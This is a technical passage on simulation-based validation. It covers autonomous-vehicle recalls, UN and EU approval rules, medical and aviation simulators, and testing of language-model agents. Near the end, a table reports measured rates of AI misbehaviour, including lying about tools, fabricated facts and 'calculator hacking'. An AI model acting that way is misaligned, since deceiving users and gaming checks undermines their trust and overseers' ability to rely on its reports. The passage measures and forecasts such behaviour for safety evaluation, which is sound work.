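The allowance k keeps the total, C, near zero while the simulator is right on average. The engineer investigates if C passes a limit h. With k = 0.05 m and h = 1.6 m, chance errors trigger a false alarm about once in 740 stops. If the real distances become 0.1 m longer, C passes the limit after about 29 stops on average.

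The stops all have to be hard, and a week of rain would look like worn brakes unless the simulator accounts for the wet road. Engineers can apply the same method to other drivers' behaviour, for instance by comparing the gaps drivers leave when cutting in front of a robotaxi with the gaps in the simulated traffic.

After recalibrating, the team can rerun the most urgent tests first. If braking has fallen from 7 to 6.5 m/s², the car needs an extra 0.55 m to stop from 10 m/s and an extra 1.24 m from 15 m/s. The most urgent tests are those in which the simulated car stopped with less than this extra distance to spare, because their results could change from pass to fail.

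### Revalidating after a software update

When the controller changes, the team can run the old and new versions on the same scenarios with the same random seeds and look at every result that differs. Comparing only the total number of failures can hide new ones. If the old version fails 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 95, the update may have fixed 45 failures and introduced 40 others, some of which may be more dangerous than any it fixed.

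A software update can disrupt a feature it was not meant to change, as happened at Waymo in 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo completed, a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

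Field monitoring detected an event on 22 September that Waymo later identified as the first known case. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo validated a fix and installed it on the affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

The fault involved both prediction and yielding, so an impact analysis limited to the prediction code would have missed it. A simulated test that ended as soon as the car stopped for the bus would also have missed it, because the mistake came afterwards. The filing has no information about which tests Waymo ran before the August release.

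Confirming that the fix worked was harder than finding the fault. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was fully installed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

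Both statements can be true. Police issued the 12 earlier citations over about seven weeks. At that rate, the chance of going two weeks without one would be only about 4%, so eight months without one strongly suggests that citations have become less frequent, although schools were closed for part of that time. But police do not see every violation. A correction can also remove one cause of a failure and leave other causes that produce the same visible behavior. NHTSA is investigating what caused the later incidents.

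Engineers can guard against this by testing a correction on more than the events that prompted it. They can reconstruct some of the real events to develop the correction and hold back others to test it, then vary both sets. For the school bus, they might change how long it waits, how many cars are queuing behind it and whether it has stopped at a junction. Installing the new version on a few cars first limits the harm if the tests missed a fault, but so few cars may not encounter enough school buses to reveal it.

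### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo described the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on 6 May. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with a defect that mattered on faster roads, where a car might slow for a flooded lane but not stop, and could then lose control.

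Waymo acted after a single event. The same day, it narrowed the ODD by changing the cars' maps and adding weather restrictions, to keep the cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, it decided on a recall while still working on a permanent fix.

The temporary measures depended on predicting where floods would occur. On 20 May, another empty car drove onto a flooded road during a storm, and Waymo paused its service in five cities, as TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports. Waymo told AJC (2026) that the flooding in Atlanta had begun before any official flash-flood advisory. It said it uses other inputs besides official weather alerts, but did not answer a question about how a car would handle flooding from a burst water main. A weather monitor might give no warning of that, so the car itself would have to recognise the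 water and stop.

Two months before the April event, Waymo had published a simulated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac, one of the world model demonstrations mentioned earlier. The scene shows that Waymo could generate images of floodwater, but not whether it had tested its driving software on flooded roads with higher speed limits, or what happened if it had. Waymo does not mention simulation in the recall filing.

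The car's response suggests that a useful test would have needed a pass criterion requiring the car to stop. The software detected the water, so more realistic images might not have changed the outcome. If the only criterion were that the car must not hit anything, a car that slowed down and drove into deep water would pass unless the simulator also modeled what water does to a car.

### Freeway construction zones

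The June 2026 recall involved more events and several causes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs on Phoenix freeways and entered planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures.

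On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and give remote staff more ways to help. It began installing the software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

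Construction zones were not a new kind of scenario, but Waymo does not say in the filing whether it had simulated these closures. It may have had no suitable scenario, or one that was easier than the real closures. The explanation about priorities suggests how a test could have been too easy. A simulated closure on an otherwise quiet freeway would not reveal that the car will enter a closed lane to get away from another hazard. The test has to include the closure and the other hazard together, as in the pairwise tests described earlier.

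On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The department said the incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the similar events in May, CBS News reports.

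Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips throughout the United States and filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Keeping the cars off freeways is the only remedy so far.

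These counts can't be turned into a failure probability without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. But they show that the evidence behind the return to freeways in June was not enough to rule out further incidents. That evidence may have included simulation, track tests or supervised driving, so the recurrence doesn't show which of them fell short. Waymo could learn more by reconstructing the autumn closures in its simulator and running the June software on them. If the simulated cars enter the closed lanes, the earlier tests were missing these scenarios. If they stay out, Waymo needs to correct the simulator before using it to test the next remedy.

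## What approval and rating bodies require of simulated evidence

Waymo's recall filings leave out which simulated tests the software had passed before release. An approval body needs that information before a car goes on sale, and it also has to decide how far to trust the simulator. Bodies in driving, medicine and aviation have divided the work between simulation and measurement in different ways:

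| Arrangement | What is simulated | What someone has to measure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules for automated driving (2026) | Vehicle, sensors and traffic, in whatever detail the manufacturer can justify | Enough real behaviour to validate the simulator, then incidents after release | A government approval authority or a designated assessor |
| Euro NCAP safety ratings (2026) | Crash-avoidance tests, with perfect perception allowed | Set qualification scenarios, then physical spot checks | Euro NCAP, a consumer rating body |
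| UVA/Padova diabetes simulator (2008) | Patients, glucose sensors and insulin pumps | Clinical data to check the simulator, then human trials of each controller | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| ACAS X collision avoidance | Encounters between aircraft | Radar tracks of real flights, then flight tests | The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |

### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

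The UN's vehicle forum voted in June for two versions of the same rules because its members belong to two different treaties. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, established one version, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, by consensus on 24 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The GTR commits countries only to consider adopting the rules into their own law, so it does not yet bind any American carmaker. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that finds it can't adopt the rules has to explain why in writing.

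UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Countries have six months to object from the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The earliest date for an approval under it is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

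Under both Regulation 185 and the GTR, the manufacturer submits a safety case. A government approval authority reviews it under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor may review it under the GTR, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

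The rules require manufacturers to justify their simulators. Elliot London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, lists the draft GTR's requirements (London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*). Manufacturers must describe where each simulation toolchain applies and its limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They must also document numerical error estimates, review the results of validation tests and explain any differences between simulation and reality. GlobalAutoRegs records that a last-minute amendment added a separate paragraph on documenting each toolchain's scope and limitations.

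For the braking car, such a document might state that the simulator covers emergency stops from 5 to 20 m/s on dry and wet asphalt, but not snow, with an error of up to 0.5 m in stopping distance. It should also warn against using the fitted delay of 0.5 s to predict the effect of faster software, because that delay includes some of the time the brakes take to build up force, which the error estimate doesn't show.

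The rules set no minimum level of detail or accuracy. London explains that a simulation's quality has to be proportionate to the risk, so a manufacturer can use a crude model for a minor question. His employer sells detailed simulators and gains from a strict reading, but he leaves the central judgement to the manufacturer and the assessor, who have to agree what error is small enough.

#### Coverage across simulation, track and road

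Regulation 185 also requires the manufacturer to argue that its tests cover the ODD. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. The manufacturer must explain how it identified and selected scenarios, including nominal ones, critical ones that need prompt action to avoid a crash, and ones in which part of the system fails. It must also give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage." The assessor then checks whether virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the safety case.

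Real-world testing is one of the three kinds of testing the regulation requires, so Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence. Neither mileage nor a coverage score would be adequate alone. The HighD motorway recordings scored 100% on a coverage measure whose tags did not include pedestrians, and a manufacturer that chooses its own metric can make the same mistake. To help find such omissions, an assessor can compare the manufacturer's scenarios with an independent list in one of the regulation's annexes, which, according to GlobalAutoRegs, covers the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

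#### Confirmatory tests

An assessor can run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's results. These need not take place on a track. The June amendments to the GTR clarify that the detailed track-test provisions apply only when a track test is conducted or required. Guidance proposed by the European Commission would also let the assessor use simulation if the scenario is within the toolchain's scope (GlobalAutoRegs). The scenario could be inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it.

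The faults a confirmatory test can find depend on whether the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, an independent one or a real car. If the assessor reruns the wet-road scenario in the manufacturer's simulator, which wrongly uses dry-road grip, the car stops again and the result matches the safety case. The rerun can reveal that the manufacturer misreported a result or selected only favourable ones, but detecting the grip error requires testing a real car on a wet road, or at least using an independent simulator.

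In April, the engineering association SAE proposed letting assessors identify scenarios missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them, with varied starting conditions and parameter ranges (GlobalAutoRegs). It also suggested defining the purpose of confirmatory testing as checking that the manufacturer's tests are "accurate" instead of "trustworthy" (GlobalAutoRegs). Accuracy is easier to test but narrower, since a manufacturer can report every result accurately and still have tested the wrong scenarios.

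#### Reporting after release

Manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences" once the cars are in use, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. The cars also need equipment that records safety-relevant data. An authority could use the reports and recordings to discover that an approved simulator was wrong, but only if someone compares the incidents with the simulated results.

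The Commission has studied which measurements could give earlier warning, using recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If you pick one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, the crash looks more dangerous about 88% of the time when judged by distance to the vehicle ahead, and 83% of the time when judged by time to collision. Because normal driving is far more common than crashing, most alarms with this accuracy would probably still be false. Automated cars may also crash in ways that these measurements do not capture.

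#### What the rules leave open

The assessment provisions are still unsettled. The United Kingdom reported in September that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment and some assessments have no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). It asked whether to keep, simplify or remove the assessment chapter, or align it with the rest of the regulation. That chapter includes the paragraph on combining coverage from simulation, track and road tests.

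A guidance document should help authorities apply the rules consistently, but the forum can't adopt it before March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). If the regulation takes effect in January, the first assessors will have to work from a draft. Japan has asked whether controllers that use a single neural network for the whole driving task need separate requirements, because their decisions are hard to trace and their behaviour can be hard to reproduce.

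### EU Regulation 2022/1426

The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they set specific performance requirements and tests, and require the manufacturer to demonstrate in documents that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its life. The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's documents.

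In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) describe the EU's credibility assessment of simulations as covering the experience of the team that built the simulator, the proof that it works and the records for tracing each result. They consider it a useful baseline, but general and qualitative. A UN regulation on driver assistance, in which a human remains responsible for the car, has a similar annex on virtual toolchains (EUR-Lex).

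The EU regulation of 2022 suggested an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but let manufacturers justify a different measure. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need 30 million hours without a death to support that limit with 95% confidence, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night 34 years. The limit is a target for the whole safety argument, and a manufacturer that relies on simulation to meet it still has to establish how large the simulator's error is.

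### Euro NCAP's virtual tests

Euro NCAP tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. It cannot keep a car off the market, but a poor rating can hurt sales. Its 2026 programme accepts simulated crash-avoidance results from manufacturers whose simulators first pass a comparison with physical tests. The comparison uses set qualification scenarios and numerical acceptance criteria, so a manufacturer knows in advance how closely the simulated and physical results must match. The UN rules differ mainly in letting the manufacturer propose its own limits.

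The simulation may assume perfect perception. This makes it much easier to build, because developers don't have to model how a pedestrian appears to a camera at dusk, and it still tests whether the car brakes early and hard enough once it detects someone. But it can't reveal perception errors, such as those that caused the planner's real-world failures in the model-car experiments.

Euro NCAP therefore repeats some scenarios in physical tests. These spot checks catch widespread errors more reliably than rare ones. If a manufacturer's predictions are wrong in 10% of scenarios, ten randomly chosen checks have a 65% chance of finding at least one error. If they are wrong in 2%, the chance falls to 18%. The checks also discourage exaggeration, since a manufacturer doesn't know which scenarios the testers will choose.

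Another weakness of fixed tests is that manufacturers can tune a car to pass them. The programme's robustness layers address this. Each layer changes something about a standard scenario and checks whether the car still avoids the collision. A system that brakes for a pedestrian only under the exact conditions of the standard test would lose points. Variations in speed or path are easy to simulate. Variations in lighting or in a pedestrian's appearance test perception, so they require physical tests if the simulator assumes perfect perception.

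### Virtual patients in place of animals

In January 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, which the body needs to bring down blood glucose. A controller reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and sets how much insulin a pump delivers. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can cause unconsciousness within hours.

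*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton, Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) describes the simulator, which has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each patient is a set of parameters for equations that describe how glucose from a meal enters the blood, how injected insulin spreads, and how strongly the body responds to insulin. Separate models add the sensor's errors and the pump's limits. The variety of patients matters more than the average patient, because a dose that suits one person can be dangerous for another who is twice as sensitive to insulin.

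Much of the underlying data came from 204 people without diabetes, whose glucose the researchers had followed with chemical tracers after a meal. To create virtual patients with diabetes, they removed the body's own insulin production from the model and adjusted other parameters. They then compared the results with clinical data, including how far a unit of insulin lowers glucose in different people and glucose traces recorded from adults and children with diabetes. This comparison checks that the virtual population resembles the real one, but it doesn't establish that any single virtual patient matches a real person.

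*Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues, 2010) reports a more direct test of the simulator, in which 20 adults in hospital used a controller designed entirely in simulation. Each spent one session with the controller and another choosing doses under a doctor's supervision. With the controller, episodes of low glucose at night fell from 23 to 5, and the share of the night spent in the target range rose from 64% to 78%. Development and approvals took less than six months, whereas animal trials would have taken years.

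The FDA accepted the simulator as a replacement only for testing on animals, whose glucose control, like the simulator's, differs from a human's. A controller that did well in simulation then went on to a trial in which doctors could intervene, so an undetected error in the simulator would probably have shown up in the trial, before anyone used the controller at home. The FDA needed the simulator to screen out unsafe controllers at least as well as animal tests did, which is a much lower standard than predicting how each patient will fare.

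Later revisions added important features that the accepted version lacked. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator: New Features* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) improved the simulation of low glucose, the main danger of an insulin overdose. It modelled how the body uses glucose faster below a certain level and how the hormone glucagon raises glucose again. A 2018 version let patients' sensitivity to insulin vary over the day. The original had covered little more than a single meal, so a controller that mishandled the early-morning rise in glucose could have passed. The FDA's 2008 decision was reasonable for a supervised one-day trial, but it could not have justified sending patients home with the controller for a year.

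### Aircraft encounters generated from radar records

Near mid-air collisions are too rare to provide enough real tests of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, so its developers built statistical models that generate very large numbers of realistic encounters.

Kochenderfer, Edwards and colleagues (2010) explain the method in *Airspace Encounter Models for Estimating Collision Risk*. They fitted Bayesian networks to radar tracks of aircraft over the United States. These networks represent how the probability of each variable depends on other variables. For example, an aircraft's rate of climb depends on its altitude and the kind of airspace, and its next turn depends on its current motion. Sampling from the networks produces new encounters that follow the recorded patterns without copying any single flight.

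Engineers run each encounter with the system and without it. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and the main result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it).

Suppose that 2,000 of a million generated encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the system and 200 do with it. The ratio is 0.1. If the model makes every kind of encounter twice as dangerous as it really is, both numbers double and the ratio stays the same. But an error in the mix of encounters can change the ratio. If the model generates too few encounters in which the other aircraft suddenly changes height, and the system handles these worse than others, the true ratio will be higher than 0.1. The ratio also doesn't show how often the system causes the danger.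 Of the 200, perhaps 150 would have happened anyway and 50 are new, so engineers count the two groups separately.

The encounter models also served as an independent test of ACAS X, which chooses its advice from a table computed in advance by optimising against a simpler model of how aircraft move. Testing on encounters from a different model can expose advice that works only under the simpler one. A driving controller needs a test outside its training simulator for the same reason.

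The FAA began flying a prototype in 2013. Flight tests used staged encounters to check the real antennas, onboard computers and radio signals, whose behavior the simulations had to assume. These tests add almost nothing to the estimate of the risk ratio, because a hundred encounters without a near mid-air collision would only put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, many times the 0.02% in the example. The approval therefore relied on simulation for the risk estimate and on flight tests to check the hardware. The estimate also applies only to traffic like that in the radar records. Delivery drones and air taxis fly differently, so a city with many of them would need new encounter models and a new estimate.

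The UN rules are broader, with one regulation covering robotaxis, lorries and private cars that have very different operational design domains. An approval under it would mean that an assessor accepted one manufacturer's argument for one system. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* similarly describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology as a whole.

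### Credible parts in an untested assembly

Carmakers seldom build a whole simulator. A tyre company may supply one model, a sensor company another and a simulation company the virtual street. Suppliers often deliver their models as compiled files, which carmakers can run but not inspect. Barbedienne and colleagues reviewed five ways of judging the credibility of simulation: NASA's modelling standard, an American framework for rating a model's maturity, two industry white papers and the EU regulation. They found that all five assess single models, and none has a systematic method for assessing a simulator assembled from several.

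Model errors that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable in total. On a dry road with the pedestrian 12 m ahead, the simulated car stops with 1.9 m to spare. An assessor might accept the perception, brake and tyre models because each one's error changes the stopping distance by no more than 0.7 m. If all three models underestimate the distance by the full 0.7 m, the real car needs another 2.1 m and hits the pedestrian.

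Connecting models can also create errors that don't appear when each model is tested separately. A camera model may match real images from a car moving steadily, and a suspension model may correctly predict that the car's nose dips under hard braking. But if the dip isn't passed to the camera model, the simulated camera stays level and keeps a pedestrian in view when a real camera might not.

The most direct remedy is to validate the assembly against real closed-loop runs. Barbedienne and colleagues note that these data often don't exist early in a design, and that suppliers and carmakers may be unable to share them. They look instead at ways to estimate how strongly each part affects the result that matters, so that engineers know where to focus.

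Local sensitivity analysis takes the least computation. It changes one parameter slightly at a time, so it needs only one more run than there are parameters. It can be badly misleading near a threshold. At 7 m/s² of braking, the simulated car stops in time, and its impact speed stays at zero after any small change. Braking therefore appears not to matter, even though at 5 m/s² the car hits the pedestrian at 3.2 m/s.

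The Morris method repeats the one-at-a-time changes from many random starting points. A large average effect marks an important parameter, and a large spread indicates that its effect depends on the others. With ten parameters and 20 starting points, this takes 220 runs. A parameter's Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear on average if you knew that parameter exactly. Computing the indices for ten parameters with 1,000 samples takes about 12,000 runs, or eight days at a minute each. The basic version assumes that the parameters are independent, but the delay and braking values are not, because engineers fitted them to the same stops.

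All these methods vary the parameters a model already has, so they can't measure the effect of something it lacks. None would have revealed that the simple stopping formula omits the build-up of brake force. Barbedienne and colleagues make the related objection that an influential parameter is not the same as an influential model. They consider statistical tests that treat each model as a whole and check whether one model's past output helps to predict another's. Such a test can identify a connection between two models, but even a strong connection doesn't show that the signal passing between them is correct.

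ISO is close to finishing a standard for assessing whole virtual test environments, both open-loop and closed-loop. It does not cover the validation of individual sensor and vehicle models. An assessor could use it alongside existing frameworks for those models, but would still need real runs of the complete system to know whether the two fit together.

The question will become more pressing if suppliers can get a driving system approved separately from the car. The United Kingdom discussed this possibility in a paper in October. A supplier could have a system assessed once and sell it to several carmakers, but it might withhold information from them, and legal responsibility could become unclear. A braking margin established on one car would not apply to a heavier one with slower brakes. The paper suggests validating the system in the vehicles that will use it.

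### Process rules or fixed thresholds

Euro NCAP's numerical criteria are easy to apply, but the UN rules have no equivalent. London suggests that a simulation's accuracy depends so much on how it is configured that comparing two toolchains is extremely difficult. The acceptable error also depends on what the simulation is used for. Suppose a rule allowed an error of 0.5 m in stopping distance, and the simulated car stopped in 10.1 m. If the pedestrian were 20 m ahead, an error several times larger would be harmless. If the pedestrian were 10.5 m ahead, the simulated car would pass the test, but the real one might need 10.6 m and hit the pedestrian.

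Manufacturers can also tune a simulator to the scenarios used to qualify it. The model-car simulator, which was much less accurate in left turns, could have passed a qualification test with only right turns. A requirement to document the calibration data might have led an assessor to ask about left turns.

A weakness of process rules is that they depend on model builders to document their work honestly and on authorities to assess it competently. Barbedienne and colleagues object that existing frameworks rely largely on model builders' own reports, with few ways to verify them. Two authorities can also interpret a phrase such as "reasonable coverage" differently. Because countries that apply Regulation 185 recognise one another's approvals, a lenient interpretation in one country can allow cars onto the roads of another. A fixed threshold, even a crude one, sets the same minimum for everyone.

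The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators told NHTSA that it preferred performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones (AAMVA (2026)). That preference makes sense for the design of the car, because new technology can make a detailed rule obsolete. It is less convincing for the simulator, because a performance requirement would itself set a numerical limit on the error allowed for a given use.

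The two approaches can work together if the manufacturer must commit to its own limits before seeing the results. Regulation 185 already calls for coverage targets, and an assessor could ask for targets for simulator error too. China is writing national rules that add detail to the GTR draft, and a group at the standards body ASAM is working on common measures of simulation quality, so shared numbers may follow. For the braking car, a manufacturer might promise an error of no more than 0.3 m in every scenario where the simulated car stops with less than a metre to spare. The assessor would then choose the speed and road surface and measure where the real car stops.

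## Applying the method to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a controller built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It reads messages and the output of other software, and it acts by calling tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Engineers can test it in the same sequence of steps as a car, although almost everything in its simulated world is text or data.

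| Part of the test | Braking car | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of scenarios | Recorded driving | Records of past conversations |
| Simulated world | Road, tyres and sensors | Mock tools and customer accounts |
| Other actors | Simulated pedestrians and drivers | A second language model playing the customer |
| Pass criterion | No avoidable collision | The right changes to the customer's account |
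| Exposure | Events per million km | Requests per 100,000 conversations |
| Validation | Track tests | Conversations with people |

The mock tools can be more accurate than any tyre model. A shop's returns system is already software, so engineers can run a copy filled with invented customer records. A refund in the copy has the same effect on an account as a real one, but the customer's behaviour is much harder to simulate.

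### From a task to a score

The benchmark τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe how it works:

1. The simulated customer receives private instructions. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.
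2. The agent receives the shop's policies and tools for reading and changing its database. It has to find out what the customer wants by asking.
3. The two models exchange messages while the agent looks things up and makes changes.
4. Scoring software compares the final database with the single correct result and searches the agent's messages for any information the task required. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

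The success rate is the share of tasks that score 1. The test is closed-loop, because a confusing question from the agent changes what the customer writes next.

The pass criterion is easy to automate, but customers often disagree with it. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people played the customer and then rated the result. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed (scored 0) to be successful, and 33% of those that passed (scored 1) to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the benchmark, but customers may also fail to notice that an agent has changed the wrong order or broken a policy.

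### Replacing the simulated customer with people

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, then repeated the tasks with 31 language models playing the customers. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one of them, so testing only with simulated customers would have overstated the agent's performance with people.

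The simulated customers were too helpful. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the customer, 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. It was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. In one product return, the simulated customer volunteered all the details and finished in three turns, while a person gave them in fragments and took eight.

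The true gap could be larger than measured. The researchers discarded conversations in which another language model judged that the participant had played the role badly. In a check on 51 conversations, that model rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had considered acceptable. If it tended to reject people who were confused or careless, it removed some of the customers who are hardest for an agent to serve.

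Seshadri and colleagues asked which people the simulation imitates worst. They recruited about 40 people in each of nine groups (22 in one of them), defined by country, age and, in the United States, dialect. Each person completed four retail tasks from a set of 18, with an agent based on GPT-4o. The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and calculated

calibration error = Σ wᵢ·|hᵢ − sᵢ|,

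where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. Taking absolute values prevents optimism on some tasks from cancelling pessimism on others. These are the results for people aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Calibration error (percentage points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
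| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |

Simulated customers matched Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) least closely. The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers than with speakers of Standard American English, and the difference grew with age. Among Americans aged 55 and over, it succeeded in 33.4% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 52.1% with speakers of Standard American English. The differences in success rates between countries were not statistically significant.

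The calibration errors are probably too high for every group, because the researchers used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks and to estimate their simulated success rates. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five runs and being placed in the 0% level, so even a perfect simulated customer would appear miscalibrated. This affects all the groups in much the same way, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

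Changing only the model that plays the customer can also change an agent's score. The same agent succeeded in 67.0% of the 115 retail tasks with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer comparing two agents' published scores therefore needs to check that both faced the same simulated customer.

Better instructions do not reliably fix the problem. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, which reduced the calibration error for Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but increased it for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Zhou and colleagues told a simulated customer to reveal information gradually and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its politeness became more like that of real people, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

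In both studies, people talked to only one agent, so the results don't show whether simulated customers rank agents in the right order. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Developers could also use the results from people to correct the simulated success rate with the control-variate method described earlier.

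### Forecasting behaviour from past conversations

Usage records show how often real customers make each kind of request, which a benchmark like τ-bench doesn't. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method called production evaluations, which tests new models on these records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a larger successor by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed.

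The researchers take random conversations with the current model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. After release, the same graders check real conversations. As in log replay, the recorded user cannot react to the new model, but the test stops after one reply, before the mismatch between them can build up. In early experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns.

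The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The team finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
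| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They were closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The 8 of 11 result overstates the method's advantage, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories selected for having changed, and nobody knows before release which categories will change.

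The method has a clearer advantage over OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past. Over three releases, the method correctly predicted whether banned content would become more or less common in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the usual test. For changes of at least a factor of 1.5, the method was right in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual test was right in 7.

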